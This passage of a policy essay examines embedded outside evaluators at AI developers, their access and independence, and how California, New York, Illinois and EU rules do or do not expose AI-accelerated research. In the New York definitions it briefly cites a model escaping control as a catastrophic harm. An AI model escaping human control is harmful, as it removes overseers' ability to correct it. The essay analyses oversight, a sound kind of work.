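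Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company can't share everything publicly because some information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their reasoning. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

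Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three levels, and evaluators at the lowest do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because the companies feared leaking trade secrets.

This arrangement suits a company that wants to avoid a race, as long as the evaluators keep its secrets. The evaluators may work for several developers, so Anthropic separates the team from the rest of METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the team's work. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. It admits that the comparison is imperfect, and one difference is that banks don't choose their examiners.

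That difference matters to a company that fears the state, because an evaluator it has invited can't seize anything and the company can end a voluntary arrangement. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider making embedded auditors compulsory at certain companies, and cite American regulators of nuclear plants and banks as models. A company that welcomed METR might fight that proposal, and doing so would be a clue to its motive.

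Money can also compromise evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay another evaluator, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or staff, or if their findings don't affect the company's decisions. It recommends that evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly.

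OpenAI has moved more slowly. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice but says the terms fall short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised. The company had fired three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. If he is right, evaluators may have good access to documents and still not hear what staff think.

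### What the law reveals in late 2026

No federal law requires developers to report how much of their research AI does, although Trump's Super Intelligence Force is considering mandatory incident reports. State and European rules partly cover the subject.

| Law | What it makes visible | To whom | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks, serious incidents within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | The public for frameworks, the state for the rest | How fast research is moving |
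| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with incidents due within 72 hours | The public for frameworks and release reports, the state for the rest | How fast research is moving, and any public report on models that stay internal |
| Illinois' SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar information, plus independent audits of compliance | The state, the public and auditors | Probably anything outside the safety rules that auditors check |
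| EU AI Act and its code of practice | How a developer has used a model to build others, and its plans for developing the model further | The EU's AI Office | Possibly models that a company never sells |

All three state laws focus on safety incidents and catastrophic risks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes how they differ, and the Illinois audits are probably the most important difference. An auditor with access to a company's internal work might notice that its AI research had sped up, but a compliance audit covers only whether the company follows the rules.

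The definitions in New York's AI safety law leave out research acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that a catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A model that made its company's research five times faster while obeying every instruction would fit none of these, and the company would have no incident to report.

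Acceleration is most likely to appear in the largest developers' summaries of risks from internal use, which are currently due every quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. But the law requires these summaries to cover risk, not speed. Companies must publish reports on models only when they deploy a new or substantially changed one. A developer that kept its best research system to itself would therefore report something about it to the state every three months but publish nothing.

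New York's incident reports are exempt from its public records law, which suits a company trying to avoid a race. The effect on fear of government takeover is less clear. A state regulator can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but it can't invoke the Defense Production Act. Other states could also see the reports, though. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

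The European code of practice comes closest to requiring companies to disclose research automation. Companies that sign it must describe how they have used a model to build others and outline how they plan to improve the model over the next six months, including with other AI systems. The code counts the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. But a company could describe how it uses AI without saying how much faster the work has become.

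It is also uncertain whether the AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Pistillo thinks it could, because the Act applies to developers who put an AI system into service "for own use in the Union". That might include an American company that lets staff in a European office use an internal system. But the Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. A company could claim this exemption for a system that does only AI research, though the claim would be weaker if its lawyers or recruiters used the system too.

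Whistleblowers could fill some of these gaps, and California has the most relevant protection. SB 53, enacted in 2025, bars developers from punishing certain employees who report to the authorities a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. It covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed that the company's research was running five times faster than it admitted would probably not qualify. A safety researcher who qualified would still have to show a danger or a violation, and undisclosed rapid research might be neither.
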